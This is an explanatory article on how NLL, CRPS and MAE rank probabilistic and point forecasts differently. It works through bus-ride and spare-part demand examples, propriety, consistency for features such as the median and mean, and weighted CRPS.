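# How the choice between NLL, CRPS and MAE changes which model ranks first, and why no single measure is neutral

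## What NLL, CRPS and MAE measure

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the mean absolute error (MAE) grade models that predict a number. Each measure assigns a penalty by comparing a prediction with the value that later occurred. A model's score is its average penalty over many cases, and the model with the lowest score ranks first. MAE grades predictions that consist of one number, while NLL and CRPS grade predictions that spread probability over many possible values. Maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a probability distribution to data, minimises NLL, while meteorologists favour CRPS. The same predictions can put the models in a different order under each measure because the formulas differ.

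### One number or a whole distribution

An app might predict that a bus ride will last 10 minutes. This is a point forecast, a single number that doesn't show how far off it may be. Another app might give a predictive distribution, which spreads probability over all possible durations. If that distribution is normal (bell-shaped) with mean 10 minutes and standard deviation 2, written Normal(10, 2), about two rides in three should last between 8 and 12 minutes.

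The density of that distribution, $f(x)$, is the height of the bell curve at $x$ minutes, about 0.20 at 10 minutes and 0.065 at 13. Density is probability per minute, so multiplying it by a short interval's width gives approximately the probability of that interval. The chance of a ride between 12.5 and 13.5 minutes is roughly 0.065 per minute times one minute, or 6.5%. The cumulative distribution, $F(x)$, is the probability that the ride takes $x$ minutes or less. Here $F(10)$ is 0.5 and $F(13)$ is 0.93.

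Quantiles go the other way, from a probability to a duration. In this forecast, the 0.9 quantile is about 12.6 minutes, the duration that nine rides in ten do not exceed, and the 0.5 quantile, or median, is 10 minutes. Statisticians call a feature computed from a distribution, such as its mean, median or another quantile, a functional of that distribution. A single functional is not enough to reconstruct the whole distribution.

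### The three formulas

Now let the ride take 13 minutes, and write $y$ for that outcome. The absolute error of a point forecast $\hat y$ is simply the distance

$$\mathrm{AE}(\hat y, y) = |y - \hat y|,$$

and MAE is its average over cases. With the median of the forecast as the point forecast, the error is 3 minutes.

NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome:

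$$\mathrm{NLL}(F, y) = -\log f(y).$$

The density at 13 is 0.0648, and minus its logarithm is 2.74. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the formula splits into three pieces, which makes the number easier to understand:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \log\sigma + \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here the three terms are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.125. The first grows with the spread. The last is half the squared miss, with the miss measured in units of the spread, so for a given miss it shrinks as the forecast widens. NLL depends only on the density at the observed value, so two forecasts with the same density at 13 minutes get the same NLL, wherever they put the rest of their probability.

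CRPS uses the whole cumulative distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\, dx.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ equals 1 if the outcome $y$ was $x$ or less, and 0 otherwise. The forecast gave a probability of 0.84 to a ride of 12 minutes or less. The ride took 13 minutes, so the symbol equals 0 at a threshold of 12 minutes, and the squared gap between it and the forecast probability is 0.71. At 11 minutes the squared gap is 0.48. At 14 minutes the forecast probability is 0.98 and the symbol equals 1, so the gap is almost 0. Adding up the squared gaps over every threshold gives a CRPS of 1.99, of which thresholds above 13 minutes contribute only about 0.002.

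The squared gap at one threshold is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. CRPS is therefore the Brier score for the event "the ride takes at most $x$ minutes", summed over all $x$.

### Two more ways to write CRPS

The integral hides how close CRPS is to an ordinary error in minutes. A second form shows it. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent random draws from the forecast. Then

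$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the draws. The step from one form to the other is short. The distance between two points is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them, so $|X-y|$ is the integral of $(\mathbf{1}\{X \le x\} - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\})^2$. Averaging over $X$ turns the integrand into $F - 2F\,\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\} + \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$. The same reasoning gives $F(1-F)$ for half of $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$. Subtract, and what remains is the square in the first formula.

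For the bus ride, a draw from the forecast lies on average 3.12 minutes from the outcome, and half the average distance between two draws is 1.13 minutes. The difference is again 1.99 minutes. Without the subtraction, the score would be lowest, on average, for a forecast that put all its probability on the median, so it would push every model towards false certainty.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, derive from this second form an exact expression for normal forecasts. (They treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their signs are the reverse of the ones here.) With $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, it reads

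$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\Big[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big].$$

Here $z$ is 1.5, the bracket is 0.994, and twice that is 1.99.

The third form runs over quantiles. It needs the pinball loss, which grades a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\alpha$:

$$\rho_\alpha(y - q) = \begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

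At level 0.9 an outcome above the forecast costs nine times as much per minute as an outcome below it. That imbalance is why the loss is lowest, on average, at the value that nine outcomes in ten stay under. CRPS is twice the integral of this loss over all levels, where $Q(\alpha)$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\alpha\big(y - Q(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

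The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves the identity with a change of variables. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) derives both the threshold form and the quantile form from one double integral over levels $\alpha$ and thresholds $x$, which shows better why they agree. At each level, the pinball loss is the integral of a constant over the thresholds between the forecast quantile and the outcome. The constant is $\alpha$ if the quantile was too low and $1-\alpha$ if it was too high. Integrating over thresholds first gives the quantile form, and integrating over levels first gives the threshold form. At a threshold below the outcome, the levels from 0 to $F(x)$ contribute, and twice the integral of $\alpha$ over that range is $F(x)^2$. At a threshold above the outcome, the levels from $F(x)$ to 1 contribute, and twice the integral of $1-\alpha$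 over that range is $(1-F(x))^2$. These are the squared gaps in the threshold form.

This form suits models that output quantiles. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model that predicts entries in tables of data, writes CRPS this way and computes the integral exactly, piece by piece, along the predicted quantile curve. *CRPS Learning* (2021) replaces the integral with an average over an evenly spaced grid of levels, commonly the 99 percentiles. For the bus ride, the average over the 99 percentiles is 2.01, close to the exact 1.99, while the average over the nine deciles is 2.20.

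### Where MAE sits inside CRPS

When a forecast puts all its probability on a single value, two draws from it never differ, so the second term of the expectation form is zero. The first term is the distance from that value to the outcome, so CRPS equals the absolute error. As Gneiting and Raftery point out, this allows a direct comparison between a model that gives one number and a model that gives a distribution. The app that predicted a flat 10 minutes scores 3 on the 13-minute ride, and the app with Normal(10, 2) scores 1.99. Had the ride taken exactly 10 minutes, the flat forecast would have scored 0 and the distribution 0.47, so spread worsens the score slightly when the centre is right but improves it by more when the centre is well off.

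NLL does not allow this comparison, because a point forecast has no density and therefore no NLL unless the evaluator assigns it a spread. The same problem arises with any distribution that puts positive probability on a single value, such as a rainfall forecast with a 40% chance of exactly zero, unless the evaluator redefines the density to account for it. CRPS needs only the cumulative distribution, which always exists.

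CRPS and absolute error are also linked through the median. At level 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error of the median, so doubling it gives the absolute error itself. CRPS is the average of the doubled pinball loss over all levels, and the median's absolute error is the value at $\alpha = 0.5$. For the bus ride, the doubled loss is 1.11 at level 0.1, 3.00 at the median and 0.79 at level 0.9.

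(The factor of two causes trouble in practice. The documentation of a Python library, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, states that the pinball loss at level 0.5 is the absolute error. By the formula on the same page it is half of it.)

### What unit each number has

The absolute error of 3 and the CRPS of 1.99 are both in minutes, so they can be compared directly, and a bus rider can understand either. The NLL of 2.74 is the negative logarithm of a density and has no everyday unit. An NLL can also be negative. A forecast with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes has a peak density of about 4, so an outcome at the centre gives an NLL of −1.38.

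Converting the times from minutes to seconds multiplies the absolute error and CRPS by 60, to 180 and 119. NLL rises from 2.74 to 6.83, because every density is divided by 60 and the natural logarithm of 60 is 4.09. Every model's NLL rises by the same 4.09, so the difference between two models on the same outcomes doesn't change. An NLL value is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and is useful mainly for comparing models.

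### Proper and strictly proper

So far these are only formulas, and plenty of other formulas would look just as sensible. What recommends a scoring rule is its behaviour on average. Let outcomes really follow a distribution $G$, let a model forecast $F$, and write $S(F, G)$ for the model's expected score. A rule is proper if

$$S(G, G) \le S(F, G) \quad \text{for every } F,$$

so that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The early motive was honesty. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes $G$ has nothing to gain by announcing something else.

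It is easy to write an improper rule by accident. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives an example that looks reasonable, which adds the forecast variance to the squared error of the forecast mean. If ride times in minutes truly follow Normal(10, 2), forecasting that distribution scores 4 + 4 = 8 on average. A forecast of exactly 10 minutes, with no uncertainty, scores 4 + 0 = 4. Lower is better, so the rule favors a model that understates its uncertainty.

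Lindgren shows that a proper score stays proper when averaged over many cases, each with its own forecast and true distribution, because the inequality that defines propriety holds in each case.

**NLL.** The expected NLL of $F$ minus that of the truth is

$$\int g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\,dy,$$

where $g$ is the true density. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is never negative. Since $\log t \le t - 1$, the integral of $g\log(f/g)$ is at most the integral of $f - g$, which cannot exceed zero, and equality requires the two densities to match. NLL is therefore strictly proper among forecasts that have densities, provided the expected score of the truth is finite.

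**CRPS.** At one threshold, the outcome falls at or below $x$ with probability $G(x)$. Expanding the square and averaging gives $F^2 - 2FG + G$, which rearranges to $(F-G)^2 + G(1-G)$. The second part does not involve the forecast at all. The gap between $F$ and the truth is therefore

$$\int \big(F(x) - G(x)\big)^2\, dx,$$

the Cramér divergence, which is zero only when the two cumulative distributions coincide. CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

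The Cramér divergence is in minutes, like CRPS, and it is symmetric, so swapping forecast and truth does not change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no unit, is not symmetric, and becomes infinite if the forecast gives zero density to a range where outcomes occur. Stretching forecast and truth by the same factor multiplies the Cramér divergence by that factor but leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence unchanged (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025, *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*).

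### Why MAE depends only on the median

MAE can also score distributions, by measuring the distance from each forecast's median to the outcome. Lindgren proves that this score is proper by considering a tiny increase in the forecast median $m$. The error grows by that step for every outcome below $m$ and shrinks by it for every outcome above, so the expected error changes at the rate $G(m) - (1 - G(m)) = 2G(m) - 1$, where $G$ is the true cumulative distribution function. This rate is negative when $m$ is below the true median, zero at the median and positive above it, so the true distribution gets the lowest possible expected MAE. Every other distribution with the same median gets the same expected MAE, however wide or lopsided it is, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

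This holds only if the point forecast is the median. Lindgren notes that much applied work uses the mean instead, and then even the true distribution can lose to a model whose mean happens to lie closer to the true median. The mean is the right target for squared error, and so for the root mean squared error (RMSE).

To compare the three measures, suppose ride times in minutes follow Normal(10, 2). We score this true distribution and two wrong forecasts, one with a mean that is a minute too high and one with twice the spread. The numbers are exact expected scores, rounded to two decimals.

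| Forecast | MAE (minutes) | CRPS (minutes) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(10, 2), the truth | 1.60 | 1.13 | 2.11 |
| Normal(11, 2), centre too high | 1.79 | 1.27 | 2.24 |
| Normal(10, 4), spread too wide | 1.60 | 1.31 | 2.43 |

The true distribution does not score zero under any of the three measures, because bus rides vary and no forecast can remove the penalty this variation causes. The true distribution alone scores best under NLL and CRPS, but under MAE it ties with the forecast that has double the spread.

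### What propriety leaves open

The forecasts in the last two rows of the table are both wrong. MAE ranks the wide one higher, while CRPS and NLL rank the one with the shifted centre higher. All three rules are proper, but they can still rank wrong forecasts differently because the inequality that defines a proper rule compares $F$ with $G$, one of which is always the truth. It doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank against each other.

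NLL and CRPS can also rank two forecasts differently, since one may be nearer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence and the other nearer in Cramér divergence. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, attribute much of the change in rankings to finite data, because the guarantee concerns an average over all possible outcomes and a benchmark has only some of them. Finite data is only part of the explanation, since the rankings in the table conflict without any sampling noise. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules will order imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that "there is no alternative" to living with this. If one of the competing models is the true distribution, enough data will put it first under both NLL and CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues observe that real forecasts rarely are the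 true distribution, so a typical comparison is between models that are all wrong, and their order depends on the score.

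## Deciding what the prediction has to get right

The ranking of imperfect models depends on the score, so a comparison has to start from what the prediction is for. A treasurer adding up a year's sales and a manager deciding how many parts to keep on the shelf need different things from the same sales forecast. If each model reports one number, the score also determines which number is best to report, and that number can be useless to the person who has to act on it.

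### The number that each score favours

Consider a shop that stocks a spare part. On 60% of days nobody wants one, and on the other 40% customers want 10. A forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly has to report a single number $x$ between 0 and 10. On a day without demand the forecast is off by $x$, and on a day with demand it is off by $10 - x$, so the expected absolute error is

$$0.6\,x + 0.4\,(10 - x) = 4 + 0.2\,x.$$

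This is lowest at 0, the median of demand. The expected squared error is

$$0.6\,x^2 + 0.4\,(10 - x)^2 = (x - 4)^2 + 24,$$

which is lowest at 4, the mean. The expected pinball loss at level 0.9 is $3.6 - 0.3\,x$, which keeps falling until $x$ reaches 10, the 0.9 quantile.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Pinball loss, level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the median | 4.0 | 6.32 | 3.6 |
| 4, the mean | 4.8 | 4.90 | 2.4 |
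| 10, the 0.9 quantile | 6.0 | 7.75 | 0.6 |

Each forecast wins one column, although all three come from the same knowledge of demand.

The pattern holds for other distributions too. The expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance from $x$ to the mean. The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the best $x$ is the mean. The argument that gave the median for MAE also works for the pinball loss, which can penalize over- and under-prediction differently. The expected pinball loss of a forecast $q$ changes at the rate $G(q) - \alpha$, where $G$ is the true cumulative distribution, so the best forecast is the quantile at level $\alpha$.

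A forecast of 0 has the lowest MAE because raising it to 1 brings it one unit closer to demand on 40 days in 100 and takes it one unit further away on the other 60. This would be true even if customers wanted 1,000 parts on each of those 40 days, and a shop that ordered to match the forecast would turn every customer away.

This problem is well known in forecasting intermittent demand, which is demand with many zeros. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) compared two standard methods with a forecaster that always predicts zero, on simulated demand, and found that MAE ranked the three wrongly for some kinds of demand. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested Google's pre-trained forecasting model TimesFM-3 and simpler methods on simulated series, some of them with demand in only 30% of periods. On those, the all-zero forecast had the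 lowest scaled MAE, between 0.668 and 0.718, although a shop that followed it would always be out of stock. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) notes that the M5 forecasting competition, which included much intermittent demand, avoided this problem by judging point forecasts on a scaled RMSE.

### Four forecasts with the same information

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to separate the effect of which number a model reports from the effect of what information it has. The simulation draws 10,000 values of a weather state $W$ between 0 and 10, and for each one draws an outcome from a skewed (gamma) distribution whose shape and scale depend on $W$. Four imaginary models are all given $W$. One reports $W$ itself, and the others report the mean, the median and the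 0.9 quantile of the outcome given $W$. Each of these four numbers is an increasing function of the others, so anyone who knew the formulas could convert one into another.

| Reported number | RMSE | MAE | Pinball loss, level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 |
| 0.9 quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 |

The mean scores best on RMSE, the median on MAE and the quantile on its own pinball loss. The mean and the median differ by only about 2% on both RMSE and MAE. The potential CRPS, which the paper introduces, turns each series into distributions before scoring and is 3.52 for all four models. On skewed data, a 2% lead may therefore reflect only that one model reports a median and the other a mean.

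The researchers then scored the same four series against the square of the outcome, which none of the models was meant to predict. The 0.9 quantile now ranked first on all three scores, only because it tended to be the largest number.

### Naming the target beforehand

The instruction "Forecast tomorrow's demand" is incomplete because it doesn't say which feature of the distribution to report. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that this omission can make a comparison misleading. It simulates a volatile asset price over 100,000 days and compares three forecasters. The statistician knows the process and reports the true mean for each day, the optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The pessimist has the lowest MAE, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97.

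The price in this simulation is the square of a normally distributed variable, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean. The statistician reported the mean and lost on MAE, because the median minimises expected MAE. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median gets an MAE of 0.86 and easily beats the pessimist.

Gneiting concludes that requesting "some" point forecast and evaluating it by "some" measure is "not a meaningful endeavor". The organiser of a comparison can instead announce the measure in advance, so that each forecaster can work out the number that minimises it, or name the feature to be forecast, such as the mean, and use a measure that is consistent for it. A measure is consistent for a feature if no other number scores better on average than the feature's true value. Propriety is the corresponding property for measures that score forecast distributions.

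The choice of measure determines which feature of the distribution a forecaster should report, but several measures can be consistent for the same feature. For positive quantities, for example, the absolute error and the absolute error of the logarithms are both lowest at the median. Gneiting therefore accepts reporting several measures as long as they are all consistent for the same feature. If they aren't, he thinks forecasters should be free to submit a different number for each. His example of an impossible task is a US Census Bureau plan to judge one set of population estimates by both RMSE and mean absolute percentage error, which are lowest at different numbers. A table that ranks a single column of predictions by RMSE and MAE has the same problem unless the distributions are symmetric, so that the mean equals the median.

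For some features, no consistent measure exists. *Forecast evaluation II* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) lists the variance among them. Suppose that demand for one part is always 0 and demand for another is always 10. Both have variance 0, so a consistent measure would need its lowest expected score at 0 for each part. Now suppose a coin toss decides which part's demand we observe, so that demand is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The expected score is the average of the two parts' scores, so it is still lowest at 0, but the variance is 25. Gneiting proves that conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst tail and a popular risk measure in finance, also has no consistent measure.

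### When one number is enough

A point score is enough when the decision depends on one feature of the distribution, the user can name that feature in advance, and a consistent measure exists for it. The treasurer needs the mean, because means add up across products and days, and squared error is a consistent measure for the mean.

The shop manager's feature follows from the costs. Let each missing part cost $c_u$ in lost business and each unsold part $c_o$ in storage. The cost of stocking $q$ when demand is $y$ is then

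$$(c_u + c_o)\,\rho_\alpha(y - q), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o},$$

which is the pinball loss times a constant. If a missing part costs nine times as much as an unsold one, the right stock is the 0.9 quantile, 10 parts. MAE corresponds to equal costs, and with equal costs stocking nothing really is the cheapest policy, at an average of 4.0 a day against 4.8 for stocking 4. So MAE is a misleading score for this shop only if a missing part costs more than an unsold one. The best stock jumps from 0 to 10 once $\alpha$ passes 0.6, that is, once a missing part costs more than one and a half times as much.

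Shortages often cost more than surplus stock. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) compared 38 forecasting methods on the records of a spare-parts supplier whose customers count an order as filled only if every part in it is available. Over 20,330 real orders, the methods' accuracy ranks and service ranks had a correlation of −0.555, so the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. The most accurate methods forecast total demand about right or too low, while methods built for intermittent demand forecast too much in quiet periods and so kept more stock. Fill rate doesn't penalize surplus stock, which helps any method that forecasts too high. The result also comes mainly from one supplier, and the paper cites earlier work on smoother retail data that found a weakly positive link between accuracy and service.

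The stock target in that study was the expected demand over the delivery period plus a margin proportional to the forecast's spread. A point score measures only the accuracy of the expected demand. When a decision depends on the spread or the chance of crossing a limit, the comparison needs a score for the whole distribution. It also needs one when a forecast serves several users with different costs, or one user who doesn't know the costs yet, because each cost ratio corresponds to a different quantile.

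Two-peaked outcomes are another case. Landsgesell and colleagues give an example in which the mean lies far from any observed value, as it does in the shop, where nobody ever wants 4 parts. They object to reporting a single feature without checking whether it describes the distribution well enough for the purpose, not to point forecasts as such.

### Weighting CRPS by what matters

CRPS averages the doubled pinball loss over all quantile levels, and each level corresponds to a cost ratio. It therefore gives every value of $\alpha$ equal importance, which is reasonable if the costs are unknown. A user who knows more can change the weights. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed comparing forecasts with two weighted versions, one for each way of writing CRPS:

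$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\, w(x)\, dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\int_0^1 \rho_\alpha\big(y - Q(\alpha)\big)\, v(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

The threshold weight $w$ selects outcomes and the quantile weight $v$ selects parts of the forecast distribution. Both scores stay proper for any non-negative weights, and setting either weight to 1 everywhere gives ordinary CRPS.

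Suppose the forecast for the bus ride is Normal(10, 2), and a rider will miss a train if the ride takes more than 12 minutes. With $w = 1$ above 12 and 0 below, a 13-minute ride has a weighted CRPS of 0.80, compared with an ordinary CRPS of 1.99. A 10-minute ride still scores 0.01, because the forecast gave some probability to rides longer than 12 minutes. Raising every value below 12 to 12, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing ordinary CRPS gives the same weighted scores. Forecasts that differ only below 12 minutes tie, so with this weight the score is proper but not strictly proper.

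The two kinds of weight can rank the same errors differently. Suppose ride times follow Normal(10, 2), and one forecast is centred a minute too low and another a minute too high. By symmetry, MAE, CRPS and NLL give the two forecasts equal expected scores. The scores in the last column of the table put all the quantile weight on level 0.9 and omit the factor of two for simplicity.

| Forecast | CRPS | CRPS weighted to rides over 12 minutes | Pinball loss, level 0.9 |
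|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(10, 2), the truth | 1.13 | 0.152 | 0.351 |
| Normal(9, 2), centre too low | 1.27 | 0.158 | 0.405 |
| Normal(11, 2), centre too high | 1.27 | 0.173 | 0.386 |

The threshold weight favours the low forecast because the true chance of a ride over 12 minutes is 16%, and the low forecast gives 7% while the high one gives 31%. The pinball loss favours the high forecast. A rider who allows the low forecast's 0.9 quantile, 11.6 minutes, will be late on 22% of rides instead of the intended 10%. With the high forecast's 0.9 quantile, 13.6 minutes, the rider will be late on 4%.

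A threshold weight makes long rides count more, but at each threshold it penalizes a probability that is ten points too low as much as one that is ten points too high. If being late is worse than waiting, the quantile weight reflects that. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) introduces an asymmetric relative of CRPS for users who mind errors in one direction more. The score and its threshold- and quantile-weighted forms are strictly proper.

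Dropping the weights and scoring only the cases in which something extreme happened distorts the score. For the rider, this would mean averaging the error over rides that took more than 12 minutes. By a theorem in Gneiting's paper, the point forecast with the lowest MAE is then the median of those rides alone, 12.8 minutes. A forecaster would score best by predicting this every day, although half of all rides take less than 10. Multiplying the score by any weight that depends on the outcome distorts it in the same way. Weighted forms of NLL need similar care, since Gneiting and Ranjan point out that a forecaster can game one earlier test based on weighted likelihoods.

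In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) compared three AI weather models with the European weather centre's physics-based model on forecasts for 2020. They turned every model's point forecasts into distributions by the same method, then scored them with threshold-weighted CRPS at many thresholds, up to and including the historical records. The ranking hardly changed with the threshold, and the AI models GraphCast and FuXi generally scored best. Because the conversion removes systematic bias, these scores compare how much information the forecasts contain, not the raw forecast values.

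In a parallel study of record heat, cold and wind in 2022, Biegert and colleagues found that scoring only the records that occurred favoured the physics-based model. With the weighted score, that model was still best a few days ahead but no longer beat the AI models consistently. The AI models predicted records less often, which the researchers think is probably because training on squared error pushes a model towards the mean, which varies less than the weather and so rarely reaches a record.

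## What each measure rewards when every model is wrong

How a score ranks imperfect models depends on which mistakes it penalizes most heavily. Under a few conditions, however, all proper scores must rank them in the same order.

### When the rankings have to agree

Suppose ride times average 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2. Traffic shifts the ride by an amount $t$, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.6, and everything else adds normal noise with standard deviation 1.2. One app has no traffic data and always forecasts Normal(10, 2). Another measures the traffic and forecasts Normal(10 + $t$, 1.2). Neither app is wrong, because ride times follow each forecast given the data that app has. The app with traffic data scores better on every measure, with an MAE of 0.96 against 1.60, a CRPS of 0.68 against 1.13 and an NLL of 1.60 against 2.11.

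Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove that under a proper score the expected penalty of the app with traffic data is no higher than the other app's. Given everything the app with traffic data knows on a particular day, ride times follow its forecast, so no other forecast has a lower expected penalty that day. Averaging over days preserves the inequality. Under a strictly proper score, the two apps tie only if they always issue the same forecast.

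Two models can have the same MAE even when one has valuable information that the other lacks. Suppose the median ride always takes 10 minutes, but the standard deviation is 1 minute on quiet days and 3 minutes on busy days, which are equally common. An app that knows what kind of day it is and an app that doesn't both have an MAE of 1.60, but the informed app has a CRPS of 1.13 and the other has 1.19.

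The proof assumes that the better-informed app knows everything the other one knows. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) lists this as one of three conditions under which all proper scores rank the models in the same order. The other two are that each model's family contains the true distribution and that its parameters have no estimation error. Under these conditions, RMSE and MAE also agree if the outcome has a symmetric distribution. If any of the three conditions fails, the order can depend on the score, and Patton calls this sensitivity "the norm, not the exception".

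Measures can rank two apps differently even when neither app is wrong. Patton gives an example in which one forecaster sees a frequent small signal and the other a rare large one, and it carries over to bus rides. Suppose traffic lights add or subtract one minute with equal chance, an open bridge adds 10 minutes to one ride in twenty, and the remaining noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 minute. One app has data only on the lights, and the other only on the bridge. Each reports the exact distribution of ride times given its data.

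| App | MAE | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the lights | 1.26 | 0.99 | 1.62 |
| Sees the bridge | 1.17 | 0.81 | 1.76 |

The app that sees the lights has to split its probability between a normal ride and a bridge delay, which raises its NLL by 0.20. The increase would still be 0.20 if the delay were an hour, because NLL depends on how well the app can tell the two cases apart beforehand. MAE and CRPS are in minutes, so they depend heavily on the length of the delay.

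Estimation error has a similar effect, since a model with the right formula but imprecise parameters is still wrong. Patton simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous five and fitted two models to the latest 36 observations, one using all five previous values and one using only two. The five-value model had the lower squared error, but the two-value model did better under other measures that are also lowest on average when the forecast is the true mean.

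The ranking of real forecasts of US inflation also depended on the measure. On squared error, the Federal Reserve staff beat a survey of professional forecasters, who beat a survey of consumers, but the order changed under measures that penalize errors in one direction more heavily. Gneiting accepts telling forecasters which feature to forecast instead of which measure will be used, but Patton's results suggest that they need to know the exact measure.

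### Three models, three orders

Suppose the true distribution is Normal(0, 1) and three models each forecast it wrongly. Model A, Normal(0, 2), has too much spread, Model B, Normal(0, 0.5), has too little, and Model C, Normal(0.5, 1), has the wrong centre.

| Model | MAE | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.798 | 0.564 | 1.419 |
| A, too wide | 0.798 | 0.656 | 1.737 |
| B, too narrow | 0.798 | 0.610 | 2.226 |
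| C, off centre | 0.896 | 0.634 | 1.544 |

MAE ranks A and B joint first and C last. CRPS gives the order B, C, A, and NLL gives C, A, B.

A and B have the right median, so both have an MAE of $\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.798$, the average distance of a standard normal outcome from 0. C's median is off by half a standard deviation.

CRPS is the average distance from a draw $X$ to the outcome $Y$, minus half the average distance between two draws. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference $X - Y$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$. When $\mu$ is 0, this gives

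$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CRPS}] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

For NLL, the average squared miss is $1 + \mu^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] = \log\sigma + \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \frac{1+\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here are the terms for each model, leaving out the constant 0.919 that every NLL contains.

| Model | CRPS: distance to outcome | CRPS: subtracted for spread | NLL: $\log\sigma$ | NLL: squared miss |
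|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A, too wide | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.693 | 0.125 |
| B, too narrow | 0.892 | 0.282 | −0.693 | 2.000 |
| C, off centre | 1.198 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.625 |

B comes last on NLL because of its squared-miss term, 2.000. The outcomes are no further from B's centre than from A's, but NLL divides each miss by the model's standard deviation. B's is 0.5, which quadruples the squared miss, while its narrower spread lowers its NLL by only 0.693.

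A's draws lie on average 0.656 further from the outcome than draws from the true distribution, which raises its CRPS by that amount, and its larger spread lowers the score by only 0.564. B's draws lie on average 0.236 closer to the outcome, which offsets most of the 0.282 that its smaller spread adds to its CRPS.

C has a moderate penalty under both scores, and its rank depends on the size of its shift. If the shift were below about 0.40, C would rank first on both CRPS and NLL. Above about 0.57, it would rank last on CRPS but still first on NLL, where it stays ahead of A until the shift reaches 0.80. The three different orders therefore depend on this particular mix of mistakes, which is not unusual.

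### Too wide against too narrow

The order of A and B on CRPS is a general result. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that a forecast too wide by some factor always has a worse expected CRPS than a forecast too narrow by the same factor, whatever the shape of the true distribution. Let $G_\sigma$ be the true distribution $G$ stretched by a factor $\sigma > 1$ around its centre, and let $d$ be the Cramér divergence, or excess CRPS. Then

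$$d(G_\sigma, G) = d(G, G_\sigma) = \sigma\, d(G_{1/\sigma}, G).$$

The first step uses the symmetry of the Cramér divergence. The second shrinks both distributions by the factor $\sigma$, which divides the divergence by $\sigma$. This turns the truth $G$ into the narrow forecast $G_{1/\sigma}$ and the wide forecast into $G$. So the excess CRPS of the wide forecast is exactly $\sigma$ times that of the narrow one. In the example, $\sigma$ is 2, and the excesses are 0.092 for A and 0.046 for B.

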